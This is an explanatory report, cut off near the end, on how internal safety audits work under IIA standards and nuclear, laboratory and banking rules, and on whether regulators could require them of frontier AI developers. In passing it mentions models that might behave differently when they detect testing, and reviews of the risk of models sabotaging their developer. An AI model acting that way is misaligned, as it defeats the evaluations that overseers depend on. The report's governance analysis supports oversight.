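# Mandatory internal safety audit: how it works in high-risk industries and whether regulators can require it of frontier AI developers

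## What an internal safety audit is and what it would mean to require one

An internal safety audit is a company's check on its own safety controls, done by people who do not report to the managers whose work they examine. Banks, nuclear plants, shipping companies and drug laboratories employ such people, often because the law requires it. In the past few years, researchers have proposed the same arrangement for frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability.

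Frontier AI developers already employ people to work on safety, but a company that sets up a safety team voluntarily can also close it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) includes both a Financial Times report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disbanded such a team in July 2026 and the company's denial. Whichever account is right, the decision was OpenAI's to make. A voluntary check is least secure when it becomes expensive, for instance when a bad test result would delay a product that a competitor is about to match. This is why people ask whether a regulator could require the check and make it last.

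### Definition and origin

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, defines internal auditing as an "independent, objective assurance and advisory service" that helps an organisation evaluate and improve its governance, risk management and controls. A control is any action people take to manage a risk, such as a rule that two employees must approve each request to copy a model's files. Assurance is an evidence-backed statement to a board or regulator that the controls are adequate and working. The team that provides it is the internal audit function, and its head is usually called the chief audit executive.

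People who write about AI often use "internal audit" loosely, for any audit that a company's own staff carry out. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, distinguishes this from the strict sense, in which the term means a standing team outside the management hierarchy that evaluates risk management to give the board assurance. If a law required internal audits only in the loose sense, a company could comply by asking one engineer to look over another's test code.

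*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) dates internal auditing to the 1930s. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) was founded in 1941 and now has more than 265,000 members, according to *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (IIA, 2026). Early internal auditors mostly checked accounts, but they now examine almost anything that might concern a board, from data security to fraud. The function is now standard in listed companies, financial firms and public bodies, though the IIA's *Statements of Position* acknowledge that not every organisation has to have one.

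### The three lines model, with an AI company as the example

Auditors use the three lines model to explain their place in a company. Operating staff own the risk (first line), specialists support, monitor and challenge them (second line), and internal audit checks both (third line). All three groups work at the same time, despite the numbering. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the model in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", revised it in 2020 and reissued it in July 2026. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, found the core structure unchanged.

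Suppose an AI company is about to release a new model. The company has a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a result crosses a threshold. The framework requires it to test whether the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the score passes a set level, the company must delay the release until stronger safeguards are in place.

The research team, the first line, trains the model, runs the tests and wants to release the model. It and the executives above it own the risk. The safety team, the second line, chooses the tests, sets the threshold, watches the results and challenges the researchers when something looks wrong. The audit team checks whether the researchers ran the tests the framework calls for and whether the people in charge acted as the results required. It has no part in training the model, writing the tests or deciding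 on the release.

Suppose the auditors pull the logs and discover that the biological test ran on a copy of the model saved three weeks before release, and that the researchers kept training the model after that. The safety team honestly reported a pass to the executives, but the version it tested is not the one the company is releasing. The auditors write this up as an audit finding, which is a recorded gap between what a control should do and what the auditor saw, with a grade, an owner and a due date.

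The finding matters most to the board. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and Schuett points out that executives may tell directors what they want to hear. The chief risk officer reports on how large the risks are, and the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report. Without the finding, the directors in the example would have approved a release based on a test that did not apply to it.

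How much technical skill does this take? Less than one might think for some audits, and a great deal for others. Gomez and colleagues sort the possible subjects into three levels:

- the model itself, including whether the tests for dangerous capabilities are any good;
- the systems around it, such as access controls, logging and incident response;
- the governance above it, such as who may approve a release and who may override a threshold.

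They judge that audits of the model give the most direct evidence on dangerous capabilities but cost the most, need scarce specialists and go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways around safeguards. Audits of governance are cheaper and go out of date more slowly. An auditor with the right to see the logs could spot the outdated biological test by comparing two dates. It is much harder to judge whether the test would have caught a dangerous model. Schuett lists several reasons it might not: the developer may have left out a relevant test, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, and a model might one day behave differently because it can tell that someone is testing it. Schuett therefore considers dependence on the ability of individual auditors one of the idea's main limits.

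A company may also not take its own policy seriously. A pause in development is very costly, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggests that auditors attend the meetings, interview staff and read the documents to see whether people are following the framework in substance or only completing its formal steps.

### Safety teams, external auditors and government inspectors

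Three other groups also check on safety and are easily mistaken for an internal audit function. They differ from it in what they can access, whom they report to and who can remove them.

| | What it can see | Whom it answers to | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | The models, tests and results it works on | Executives | Executives |
| Internal audit function | Any people, records and systems it needs for its work | The board | The board |
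| External auditor | Whatever the contract or the law opens to it | Whoever appointed it, and sometimes a regulator as well | Whoever appointed it, often the company |
| Government inspector | Whatever the statute entitles the agency to demand | The agency | The agency |

The safety team is the group most likely to be mistaken for internal audit because it challenges the researchers, but it also takes part in the decisions. According to the IIA's 2020 text, specialists on the second line are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. IIA-Australia (2026) places operating staff and risk specialists inside the line management structure, and only internal audit outside it. Managers can also dismiss the specialists. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026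 and accused them of a "breach of trust".

The boundary between operating staff and specialists is unclear in practice. Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, complains that the 2026 wording is so broad that information security, finance and many other departments fall on both sides of it. For example, an AI safety team that builds a filter to block dangerous requests and also measures how well the filter works is both operating a control and monitoring it. Marks's criticism applies less to internal audit, because the IIA has a workable rule that auditors must not give assurance on anything for which they are, or recently were, responsible. A company therefore could not turn its safety team into an audit function by renaming it, because the team would be auditing its own tests.

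An external auditor is an outside party that a company hires, or a regulator assigns, to examine the company and report on it. Schuett regards outside auditors and supervisory authorities as more independent than any internal team, which seems right in that they are not the company's employees. But outsiders tend to examine less of the company. AI developers already commission outside evaluations, for example from METR on dangerous capabilities and from Apollo Research on deception. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that such work extends to a developer's governance or to compliance with its own safety framework. It also misses much of what happens when staff use a powerful model inside the company before release. An internal team is there all year and, if the board backs it, can request any information it needs.

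A company may outsource some or all of its internal audit. Gomez and colleagues treat an in-house team, a mixed team under an internal chief audit executive and a fully outsourced service as three versions of the same function. Whether the work counts as internal audit depends more on the task and the reporting line to the board than on who employs the auditors.

A government inspector works for the regulator and is the only one of the four whom the company cannot remove. The inspector may also have legal power to enforce a demand, while an internal auditor can only report problems and press for changes. But an agency has to spread its inspectors over many companies, and an outside inspector must first learn where to look. Internal audit complements inspection because a regulator that requires it is in effect making the company pay for a permanent examiner who already knows how it operates.

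### Existence and survival

Whether a regulator can require internal audit depends on whether it can make a company set up an audit function and whether it can make the company maintain that function's independence, staff and access over time.

A regulator can fairly easily verify that an internal audit team exists, because the company can show it a charter, a budget and the name of a chief audit executive. Six AI companies promised the White House something close to this in a September 2026 accord, which includes an internal team to check that controls work. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. A statute could turn such a promise into a duty, but a company might satisfy that duty at first and have very little of the team left a few months later.

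The three lines model gives auditors only limited protection. Under it, the board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves the audit plan and funds the audit function. This protects auditors from managers but not from the board, and where a founder dominates the board, both threats may come from the same person. Protection from the board has to come from outside the company, through a legal duty to maintain the audit function with its independence and resources intact. One might call this a continuity duty.

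Such a duty would have to address three ways an audit function can stop working. The most obvious is abolition, where the board dissolves the team, or the chief audit executive leaves and nobody fills the post. Outsiders can usually see this, and a legislator can forbid it in one sentence.

An audit function can also be weakened gradually, by starving it of staff and access. For example, a team of twelve might lose three people to a hiring freeze, then lose direct access to the training logs on security grounds, and soon need three years to cover what it used to cover in one. Each step may have a respectable reason. Gomez and colleagues themselves warn that giving auditors technical access raises the risk of leaks, so a manager who restricts it may be acting in good faith. The IIA's *Roles and Responsibilities of Governance* (2025) ties the function's resources, independence and competence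 to the support of the board and senior management, which a starved team has lost. To prevent this, a regulator needs a measure of how much staff and access is enough, and there is no settled measure for AI auditing.

A captured audit team can look intact on paper, but its reports grow milder because the auditors come to see matters as the managers do, or because their head learns which findings are bad for a career. Schuett names capture by senior management as one of the limits of internal audit. Capture can also happen openly, through a reorganisation. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI put safety and research under one vice-president in July 2026. A company is free to reorganise a safety function in this way, but doing the same with an audit team would immediately end the team's independence. The less visible kind of capture is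 probably the hardest of all to legislate against, since everything a regulator can check from outside may be in order.

A continuity duty could also be too strict, because companies can have good reasons to reorganise. The Next Web gives the case for spreading risk specialists among the engineering teams, which is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings and forget them. A law that banned reorganisation would block improvements as well as evasions. It would only need to require that, after any change, someone independent still does the checking, with enough people and access.

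### What a condition of operation adds

Regulators can impose such a duty through a licence, a certificate, a rule or an order. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. A certificate is a document, usually valid for a limited period, in which an authority or a body acting for it attests that a company, plant or ship meets a standard. A rule binds every company of a given kind, while an order binds one named company, typically after the regulator has found something wrong.

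A condition of operation is a duty that a company must keep meeting in order to hold a licence, a certificate, a stock exchange listing or some other permission to do business. If a company breaches an ordinary legal duty, the regulator must discover the breach, prove it and seek a penalty, while the company carries on. A very rich company may decide that the fine is cheaper than the audit team. Breaching a condition of operation puts the permission itself at risk, and the company commonly has to show at each renewal or inspection that it still complies. This suits an ongoing duty, because compliance is checked on a schedule and not only after a scandal.

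A threat to close a company can be too severe to be believable. Few regulators would close a major company over four vacancies in its audit department. They need smaller steps, such as barring new products until the company has filled the posts. Regulators can also attach conditions only to a permission, so where a company can do business without one, they have only rules and orders to work with.

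## How internal auditors are kept independent of the people they audit

A regulator that requires internal audit must specify what the company has to maintain, whichever legal tool it uses. Most of these requirements concern the auditors' independence, because a board learns little from auditors who depend on the managers they audit.

The professional baseline is the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), in force since January 2025. The Standards distinguish independence, which is the audit team's freedom from conditions that could bias its work, from objectivity, which is an individual auditor's unbiased state of mind. A company can make the team independent by deciding whom it reports to and who sets its pay. The company has much less control over objectivity and can mostly just remove reasons for auditors to lose it.

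The mandatory duties in the Standards, marked "must", fall on the chief audit executive and the audit staff, not on the company. The Standards list what the board and senior management should do as "essential conditions". The chief audit executive may agree with them that a condition is unnecessary, but must record the reasons and what will compensate for its absence. If the board or senior management refuses a condition that the chief audit executive considers necessary, the chief audit executive can only document the refusal and make the record available to an outside assessor. A law that simply told AI companies to follow the Standards would therefore leave them room to negotiate over some of the most important protections, including those on appointment, budget and access.

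### The working parts

Auditors get their authority from a charter, a document in which the board sets out what they may examine, whom they report to and what help managers owe them. Without one, a manager who dislikes an audit can argue that the auditors have no right to examine the subject. The simplest way around a charter is to write it narrowly, since the Standards allow a scope that covers only part of an organisation. An AI company's charter could cover payroll and office security but leave out tests for dangerous capabilities. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026), guidance from an international body of banking supervisors, closes this gap for banks by including all their activities in the scope of internal audit, even outsourced work.

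The chief audit executive usually reports to the board or its audit committee on the substance of the work, and to a senior executive, ideally the chief executive, on day-to-day administration. Reporting to the board stops executives from softening or burying a report before directors see it. This protection is weakest when the auditors also audit their administrative boss. The Institute of Internal Auditors gives the example of a chief audit executive who works under the chief financial officer and audits the treasury, which the same officer runs. At an AI company, the equivalent would be an audit head who works under the vice-president for research.

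Executives can also prepare the board for bad news from the auditor. The Standards recommend that the board meet the chief audit executive without management at least once a year, but they require the chief audit executive to coordinate communications to the board with senior management. This is sensible because executives may be able to correct factual errors, but it also means that they often know what the auditor will report and can talk to the directors first. Where an organisation has no governing body, the Standards let its head count as the "board", which makes the reporting line almost meaningless.

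The Standards protect the head of audit's job more than their pay. The board should "authorize the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive", so an executive cannot dismiss a head of audit who causes trouble without the board's approval. But the board only gives "input" to senior management on appraisal and pay, so an executive may still be able to reduce the head of audit's bonus. The Basel Committee goes further and expects banks to set auditors' pay independently of the business lines and risk specialists they audit, though this does not rule out influence from the chief executive.

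Even a well-meant pay scheme can bias an auditor. The Institute of Internal Auditors warns against judging auditors mainly on the opinions of the managers they audit, the number of findings, or revenue growth in the area under review. An AI company that pays its staff partly in shares could create a similar problem to rewarding revenue growth, because an auditor whose finding delays a major release might reduce the value of their own shares. The company could pay auditors entirely in cash, but then it might struggle to recruit people who could earn far more as engineers.

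If the board approves a separate budget for internal audit, managers can't respond to an unwelcome audit by cutting the tools and posts needed for the next one. The chief audit executive must tell the board if resources do not cover the audit plan. But a cautious chief audit executive who expects no more money can shorten the plan until it fits the budget, and then truthfully report no shortfall. The Standards partly remedy this by requiring the chief audit executive to explain to the board why the plan leaves out any high-risk area. Directors who read the explanation would at least know that nobody was auditing, for example, the security of the company's model files.

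Auditors also need access to records and staff, or managers will choose the evidence for them. The Institute of Internal Auditors and the Basel Committee both call for unrestricted access, and the Basel Committee includes the minutes of every decision-making body in a bank. Auditors can easily report a refusal to the board, so delay is probably a more common tactic. The Institute counts late delivery of information as interference, but an engineer can always cite a launch deadline as the reason for handing over logs a week late. Managers can also make the real decision in a private chat and keep anything useful out of the minutes.

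Auditors are barred from auditing their own recent work because people tend to overlook their own mistakes. The Standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if the auditor was responsible for the activity within the previous 12 months. The Basel Committee asks for a "sufficiently long" cooling-off period without specifying its length. It also keeps auditors from designing or operating controls, though managers may ask for their views.

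This protection has two gaps. First, an audit team may advise on a new control and later audit it, as long as the chief audit executive confirms that the advice does not impair objectivity and assigns staff accordingly. Second, 12-month cooling-off rules cover only an auditor's past work, so an auditor who hopes to join the research team next year still has a reason to be lenient with it now. The Basel Committee does address later work by outside experts, saying they should not sell consulting to a part of the bank they have recently audited.

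The Standards also require an independent assessor to review the internal audit function at least once every five years, and the board should receive the full results directly from the assessor. The review is meant to catch a team that has grown lax without noticing. A company can choose a cheaper version, in which the auditors assess themselves and an outsider validates the result. The five-year interval is a bigger weakness for AI. It may be tolerable in a business that changes slowly, but an AI developer's models, tests and most of its staff could all change between reviews. The Standards permit more frequent reviews and suggest them after changes of leadership or heavy staff turnover.

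### Three legal versions

Nuclear regulators, drug regulators and bank supervisors have each written their own requirements for auditor independence. The US nuclear rule, *Appendix B to Part 50*, dates from 1970. Its first criterion requires that quality assurance staff have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, propose solutions and check that they work. These staff must also report to managers senior enough to give them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

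In the mid-1970s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large company that tested drugs and chemicals for other firms, had fabricated results of animal studies. The scandal led to the FDA's laboratory rules of December 1978, which included a section entitled *Quality assurance unit*. According to FindLaw's copy of the section (21 CFR 58.35), the unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and carry out the study it is checking. A parallel rule in the federal environmental protection code, listed on eCFR as *Quality assurance unit*, has the same wording.

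The bank principles are guidance for supervisors, who apply them within national law. The Basel Committee (2012) issued them with the lessons of the financial crisis in mind. In February 2026 it published a consolidated draft of all its guidance for comment, adding no new expectations (Basel Committee, 2026).

| | US nuclear plants | US drug-testing laboratories | Banks under the Basel principles |
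|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | Quality assurance staff, including inspectors and auditors | A quality assurance unit | An internal audit function |
| Independent of what | Cost and schedule, where these conflict with safety | The staff of the study in question | The audited activities |
| Reports to | A sufficiently high level of management | Laboratory management and the study director | The board or its audit committee |
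| Limits on who may check | Auditors may not have direct responsibility for the area | Nobody working on a study may check it | Auditors must wait before auditing an area where they used to work |
| Rule on auditors' pay | None | None | Independent of the business lines and risk specialists |

The nuclear rule is the least strict of the three about structure. It does not require a reporting line to the board, and a plant may organise its quality staff in various ways as long as they have the necessary freedom. Many of these staff would belong to the second line in the three lines model, because they inspect work as it happens. But only the nuclear rule explicitly mentions schedule pressure, which is the pressure auditors are most likely to face. A quality engineer faces it when a repair is running late and someone senior wants to restart the reactor. Release dates put similar pressure on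 AI companies, so the rule's wording would also work well for them.

Whether independence is "sufficient" is hard to check. An organisation chart shows whether auditors report to the board, but to find out whether they were free enough from schedule pressure, an inspector has to learn what happened when safety and the schedule conflicted. The regulator has used the same test for reorganisations. Under the NRC's *Quality assurance program change*, a rule written for a nuclear waste repository, a reorganisation does not count as a reduction in commitments if the quality staff keep their authority and their independence from cost and schedule.

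Under the laboratory rule, the quality unit inspects each study while it is under way and must immediately report any serious problem to the study director and management. At the end, it checks that the final report matches the raw data, which should reveal fabricated results. It then signs a statement, included in the report, that lists the inspection dates and when it reported its findings. This makes the unit harder to bypass, because a report without the statement is visibly incomplete and a false statement can be traced to the person who signed it.

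The rule requires separation only "for any given study", so it also seems to let a scientist check one study while working on another. A small laboratory can then draw its checkers from people who understand the science, but two colleagues who check each other's work may both decide to be lenient. Because of this risk, the Institute of Internal Auditors does not accept two organisations reviewing each other as independent in outside quality reviews, although it may accept a rotation among three or more.

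The Basel principles give auditors the strongest position in the organisation. They also make the supervisor responsible for regularly assessing whether the auditors have enough standing and authority within the bank, so the bank is not the only judge. The principles were written for an industry with many experienced auditors and a supervisor that already visits every large bank. Frontier AI has neither so far, which makes it harder to staff an independent team.

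### Independence and competence

The people who understand a piece of work best are usually those who do it, which makes it hard to find auditors who are both expert and independent. Someone who has built tests for dangerous capabilities is more likely than a career bank auditor to notice a flawed test, but may have written that test or have friends who did. Schuett found few candidates with expertise in both AI and internal audit, and suggested that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance experts in auditing.

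Cooling-off periods make the shortage worse. Gomez and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so about three releases would pass before a safety engineer who joined the audit team could audit their old area. By then some of their knowledge would be out of date. But the rule covers only activities for which the engineer was responsible, so someone who used to test for biological risks could audit cybersecurity tests straight away.

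Schuett notes that auditors can also use AI to make up for gaps in their own knowledge. However, if auditors at an AI developer use the company's own model to search the logs for signs that the model misbehaved, they are relying on the system they are supposed to check. Using another developer's model would avoid this, but the company may not want to show its logs to a competitor's system.

Companies mostly deal with the shortage of skills through their choice of who does the audit work. Gomez and colleagues compare three arrangements.

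In-house auditors are employees, so they know how the company works in practice, can follow a problem for years and can handle secret material without sending it outside. But outsiders may not trust a company's audit of itself. Gomez and colleagues cite the example of Anthropic, which had METR, an outside evaluator, review its report on the risk of sabotage by its models. This was not an internal audit, but it suggests that a developer may want outside support for its assurances even when it has the expertise to produce them.

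In a co-sourced arrangement, an in-house chief audit executive runs the function and brings in outside specialists for particular audits, which gives the team skills it could not keep on its payroll all year. The executive can also keep the most sensitive material from the outsiders, but this limits what they can confirm. In the sabotage review, METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions, without inspecting most of the sensitive evidence directly. A company also has to settle in advance who is responsible for each finding, or the in-house and outside auditors may each leave the follow-up to the other.

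Outsourcing the whole function is the quickest way to start, because the provider already has a method and experience from other companies. Surveys cited by Gomez and colleagues also found that stakeholders trust external assurance more, but this doesn't show that outsiders find more problems. An outside firm knows less about the company's technology and needs the widest access to its secrets. It may also be selling the company consulting or software, or hoping to renew its contract, which can make it as dependent on management as any employee.

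Companies can move between these arrangements as they grow. Monzo, a British online bank, outsourced all of its internal audit work in 2018, later moved to co-sourcing and had a largely in-house team by 2024. The Basel Committee recommends that large banks use their own staff and hire outside help only for limited, specific tasks. It also wants bank auditors to learn from the experts they hire, for example by working alongside them. Gomez and colleagues likewise conclude that an in-house chief audit executive who can call on specialists gives AI developers the most flexibility. This seems right for a company with dangerous secrets and few qualified auditors, provided that the chief audit executive chooses the specialists, rather than the research department.

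### Capture

Capture usually works through informal influence, as Schuett points out. Managers have that influence because auditors depend on them for careers, information and goodwill.

Career dependence is the easiest kind to reduce. If the board controls the appointment, dismissal and pay of the chief audit executive, that person has less to fear from other executives. Some laws also restrict dismissal of the head of a control function. But these protections do little for junior auditors, many of whom may see audit as a step towards a better-paid job elsewhere in the company. The Basel Committee encourages banks to rotate auditors between subjects, because repeating the same task can dull their judgement, and allows staff to move between audit and other departments. Moves between departments bring in knowledge, but they also mean that auditors may later work for managers they have audited.

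Auditors with access rights depend less on managers for information, but only where they know what to ask for. In the earlier example of the outdated biological test, the auditors could compare two dates because they knew the logs existed and what they recorded. If an important experiment is missing from every list the auditors have seen, they will probably hear about it only if somebody tells them. Technical staff on the audit team and a confidential way for employees to raise concerns both help with this problem. Schuett proposes that internal audit serve as a contact point for whistleblowers, although that is not one of its usual roles.

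Goodwill is the hardest to deal with because good audits need it, and no charter can set how close auditors should be to the people they audit. Schuett adapts a list of success factors for audits of computer systems, and several depend on the people under audit: support from senior management, quick answers to questions, and a relationship based on honesty and trust. An auditor may get slower answers after writing a harsh report, but one who is always pleasant may get excellent cooperation and gradually stop asking difficult questions.

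The formal checks on capture rely heavily on people who may themselves be captured. The chief audit executive must confirm the function's independence to the board at least once a year, but one who has grown close to management may sincerely report that it is independent when it no longer is. The Institute of Internal Auditors also requires auditors to show "professional courage" and treats minimising or concealing findings as discreditable conduct. An honest auditor can cite these rules in an argument with a manager, but they do less to stop an auditor from dropping a doubtful point from a draft because it no longer seems worth the trouble.

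Outsiders can sometimes notice problems that internal auditors no longer see. For this reason, Schuett recommends complementing internal audit with external auditors and independent red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses. The Basel Committee has supervisors meet a bank's internal auditors regularly, if necessary without senior management, and asks supervisors to consider meeting a former head of audit about why they left. These meetings also give auditors someone to turn to when the board itself is the problem, which no reporting line inside the company can do.

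## How an audit runs, from the yearly plan to a closed finding

The Institute of Internal Auditors describes internal auditing as a cycle that begins with a list of everything auditors could examine and ends when they confirm that managers have fixed the problems they found. In practice the steps overlap, and auditors return to earlier ones when they find something unexpected.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
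|---|---|---|
| List possible subjects | Organisation charts, strategy papers, system inventories | A catalogue of things to audit |
| Score them by risk | The catalogue, past incidents, managers' risk ratings, earlier audits | A ranking |
| Approve a plan | The ranking, the staff and skills available | The year's audits, with the board's approval |
| Set criteria | Company policies, laws, industry standards | A programme of tests |
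| Gather evidence | Logs, records, interviews, direct observation | Working papers that another auditor could follow to the same result |
| Write and grade findings | Gaps between the criteria and the evidence | A report |
| Agree fixes | The findings and the managers' proposals | An action, an owner and a due date for each finding |
| Verify fixes | The owner's statement that the work is done | A closed finding, or one that stays open |
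| Escalate | Late or refused fixes | A decision by senior management or the board |

### Choosing what to audit

Auditors call their list of possible subjects the audit universe. A subject can be a team, a system, a process or an outside supplier. The usual mistake is to leave something off the list, which means nobody will score or schedule it. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Developing a Risk-Based Internal Audit Plan*, a practice guide from 2025, mentions that some organisations compare the list with their organisation chart. At an AI company, this would catch a new department but probably not a script that three engineers wrote to let a model launch its own experiments.

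Gomez and colleagues show how to build the list of audit subjects by working backwards from a harm. In their example, outsiders use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack. They trace the ways this could happen and mark each point where a control should stop it. The list then consists of the tests for cyber capabilities, the filter on harmful outputs, the monitoring of use after release, the incident response team and the release decision. This method ties every audit to a danger, but it covers only the routes to harm that somebody has thought of.

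Auditors score each subject by estimating its inherent risk, which is the risk before managers do anything about it, and its residual risk, which is the risk that remains with the controls in place. They commonly rate impact and likelihood on a scale such as 1 to 5 and combine the two. In an example risk register invented by Gomez and colleagues, theft of the model's files scores 15, a capability test that misses something dangerous scores 10, and staff misuse of an unreleased model scores 8.

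These scores can mislead in two ways. First, if auditors only multiply the ratings, a catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 1 gets the same score as a nuisance with an impact of 1 and a likelihood of 5. Auditors can override the result, and the practice guide advises them to write down why. Second, a residual score assumes that the controls work, which is what the audit is supposed to check. If everyone trusts a filter, the risk it is meant to reduce can score low, and the filter can be left off the audit plan. For this reason, the Institute of Internal Auditors lets auditors rely on managers' risk information only after concluding that the company's risk management is effective.

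Auditors use the scores to help decide how often to audit each subject. In the practice guide's example, they return to high-risk subjects at least once a year or every 12 to 18 months, to moderate ones every 19 to 24 months, and to low-risk ones every 25 to 36 months or never. The chief audit executive then has to fit these audits into the available staff hours. The guide starts from 2,080 working hours a year for each full-time auditor and subtracts leave, training and meetings. A sample plan by Gomez and colleagues allows 100 days for an audit of cyber capability tests, 100 for one of the safety filter and 80 for one of incident response. Together, these three audits would take 280 days, which is more than the 260 eight-hour days in one auditor's 2,080 hours.

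The board approves the plan and any significant change to it. Directors find it hard to notice what a plan leaves out, so the Institute suggests that the draft also list the audits that would come next with more resources. This takes almost no extra work and shows the board what a larger budget would buy. A sound plan can still fail later if other work replaces an audit, for example when a vice-president asks the auditors for advice on a new process and the advice takes the place of an audit that the vice-president did not want. The chief audit executive must tell the board about such conflicts.

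### Testing design and testing operation

Each audit needs criteria, which are statements of how things should be. If the company's own criteria are adequate, the auditors must use them. If not, they must settle on better ones with the board or senior management. A safety framework that promises "appropriate testing before significant internal use" gives an auditor almost nothing to test, since any manager can claim that their testing was appropriate. The main result of the audit may then be that the rule is too vague. Agreeing the criteria with managers before the audit testing starts also helps, because managers are likely to dispute them after seeing a bad result.

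Suppose an AI developer has a clearer rule that no new internal use of a model can start without a completed safety test. A new internal use might be letting the model edit the code that trains its successor. In a test of design, auditors work out whether this control would keep the risk down if everybody followed it. In a test of operation, they check whether people followed it over some period.

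The auditors would test the design by reading the procedure, following one request from start to finish and looking for ways around it. They might discover that the system that grants access accepts "test pending", or that the rule does not specify which version of the model has to pass. They would test the operation by pulling the records of real cases and comparing dates. A control can pass one test and fail the other, for example when every engineer follows a rule that lets the wrong version through, or when nobody reads a well-written rule. Auditors often begin with the design, since there is little point in checking whether people follow a rule that would not help.

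Gomez and colleagues consider procedures and system documents enough to judge design, but say that judging operation also requires interviews, incident records and logs. They give the example of METR, which reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether people could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to reach dangerous capabilities. METR made useful recommendations, but it worked only from documents about the method, so its review gave assurance only about design. To show why operation matters, they cite the audits of Boeing's 737 MAX, which found a systematic failure to follow documented procedures.

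A company that restricts its auditors' access therefore pushes them towards testing how controls are designed. Directors who read that the controls are "adequate" may not realise that nobody checked whether staff use them. The auditors should say so in their report, and the Institute of Internal Auditors requires them to explain any limits on the scope of their work.

### How many cases to check

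Suppose that staff at this developer started 400 new internal uses in the first half of the year. If the auditors don't have time to read 400 files, they can draw a random sample. Let p be the share of cases that broke the rule. One case drawn at random is clean with probability 1 − p, and n cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of catching at least one violation is therefore:

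1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5% of cases break the rule, a sample of 25 has about a 72% chance of including a violation, and a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance. Catching rarer violations takes much larger samples.

| Share of cases that broke the rule | Chance with 25 cases | Chance with 60 cases | Chance with 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% | almost 100% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | almost 100% |
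| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |

The formula assumes that the pool of cases is much larger than the sample. If 20 of 400 uses (5%) broke the rule, the exact chance that a sample of 60 would include at least one violation is slightly higher than the formula gives, about 96%. Roughly one sample in 28 would still contain none. A clean sample is good evidence that violations are uncommon, but it can't show that there were none.

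The formula also assumes that the auditors have a complete list to sample from, which is probably its weakest point in practice. If they use the safety team's register of tests, they will miss the engineers who skipped both the test and the register. The access logs would be a better source, because they record a new use whether or not anyone asked for permission. However, the logs may be deleted before the auditors need them. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, a company had deleted key data under its normal retention rules before anyone could investigate an incident. Under the Institute's Standards, auditors who cannot obtain the evidence they need must consider reporting that as a finding.

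Auditors can also miss violations in the cases they sample. If they recognise only half of them, perhaps because some test reports look complete but aren't, the effective p falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the chance of finding at least one violation in 60 cases drops from 95% to 78%.

Software can reduce the need for sampling, and the Institute encourages auditors to use it to test every case where they can. If a database holds the start date of each use and the completion date of its test, a short script can compare all 400 pairs. The auditors can then keep their sample for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the test suited the use.

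Sampling doesn't help with rare events such as major model releases, which come about every 110 days, or three times a year. If one of three releases broke the rules and the auditors examined only one, they would have a one-in-three chance of picking the right one, so they have to examine all three. The sample plan allows 100 days for one audit of a model's tests, so three audits would take 300 days of work a year. It also makes sense to examine every case of any internal use where a single violation could be disastrous, because a sample only estimates how often violations happen, and even a low rate could mean a disaster.

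### A specimen finding

Suppose the auditors sample 60 of the 400 cases and find that three started before the safety test was complete. Their finding might read as follows.

| Part | Text of the finding |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The safety framework requires a completed safety test before any new internal use of a model starts. |
| Condition | Staff started 400 new uses between 1 January and 30 June. In a random sample of 60, three began 2, 9 and 16 days before the test was complete. In one of them, the model could edit training code. |
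| Cause | The access system accepts "test pending" and grants access without checking the result later. Teams under deadline pressure have learned to choose this option. |
| Consequence | A model can act on sensitive systems before anyone has checked it for harmful behaviour. At the same rate, about 20 of the 400 uses would have broken the rule. |
| Grade | High |
| Owner | The head of research infrastructure, who controls the access system |
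| Date | Manual check of all pending cases by 15 August; removal of the "test pending" option by 30 September |

The estimate of 20 is rough. With three violations in 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 14%, or 4 to 56 of the 400. A careful auditor would report this range, because a manager might otherwise dismiss the figure as a guess.

Auditors often get the cause of a finding wrong. The Institute of Internal Auditors wants them to keep asking why the gap exists, and to work through that question with managers, who may know more about the reasons. Here the cause is a menu option that somebody can remove. If the auditor wrote instead that three engineers forgot the rule, the result would probably be a reminder email and the same finding next year.

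Managers are more likely to argue about the grade, since directors may read only the findings marked "high". The chief audit executive can limit these arguments by setting one grading method for all audits in advance. If the two sides still disagree, the auditors do not have to change a finding without a valid reason, and they must have a procedure that lets both sides state their positions. These rules help an auditor who wants to keep the original grade, but a tired auditor may still accept "medium" to get quick agreement on everything else.

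### Fixing, checking and escalating

Managers are responsible for the fix, and auditors discuss with them whether it is feasible and worth its cost. Whoever is assigned a finding must have the power to make the change. The leader of one of the three teams, if assigned this finding, could have promised better behaviour but could not have altered the access system.

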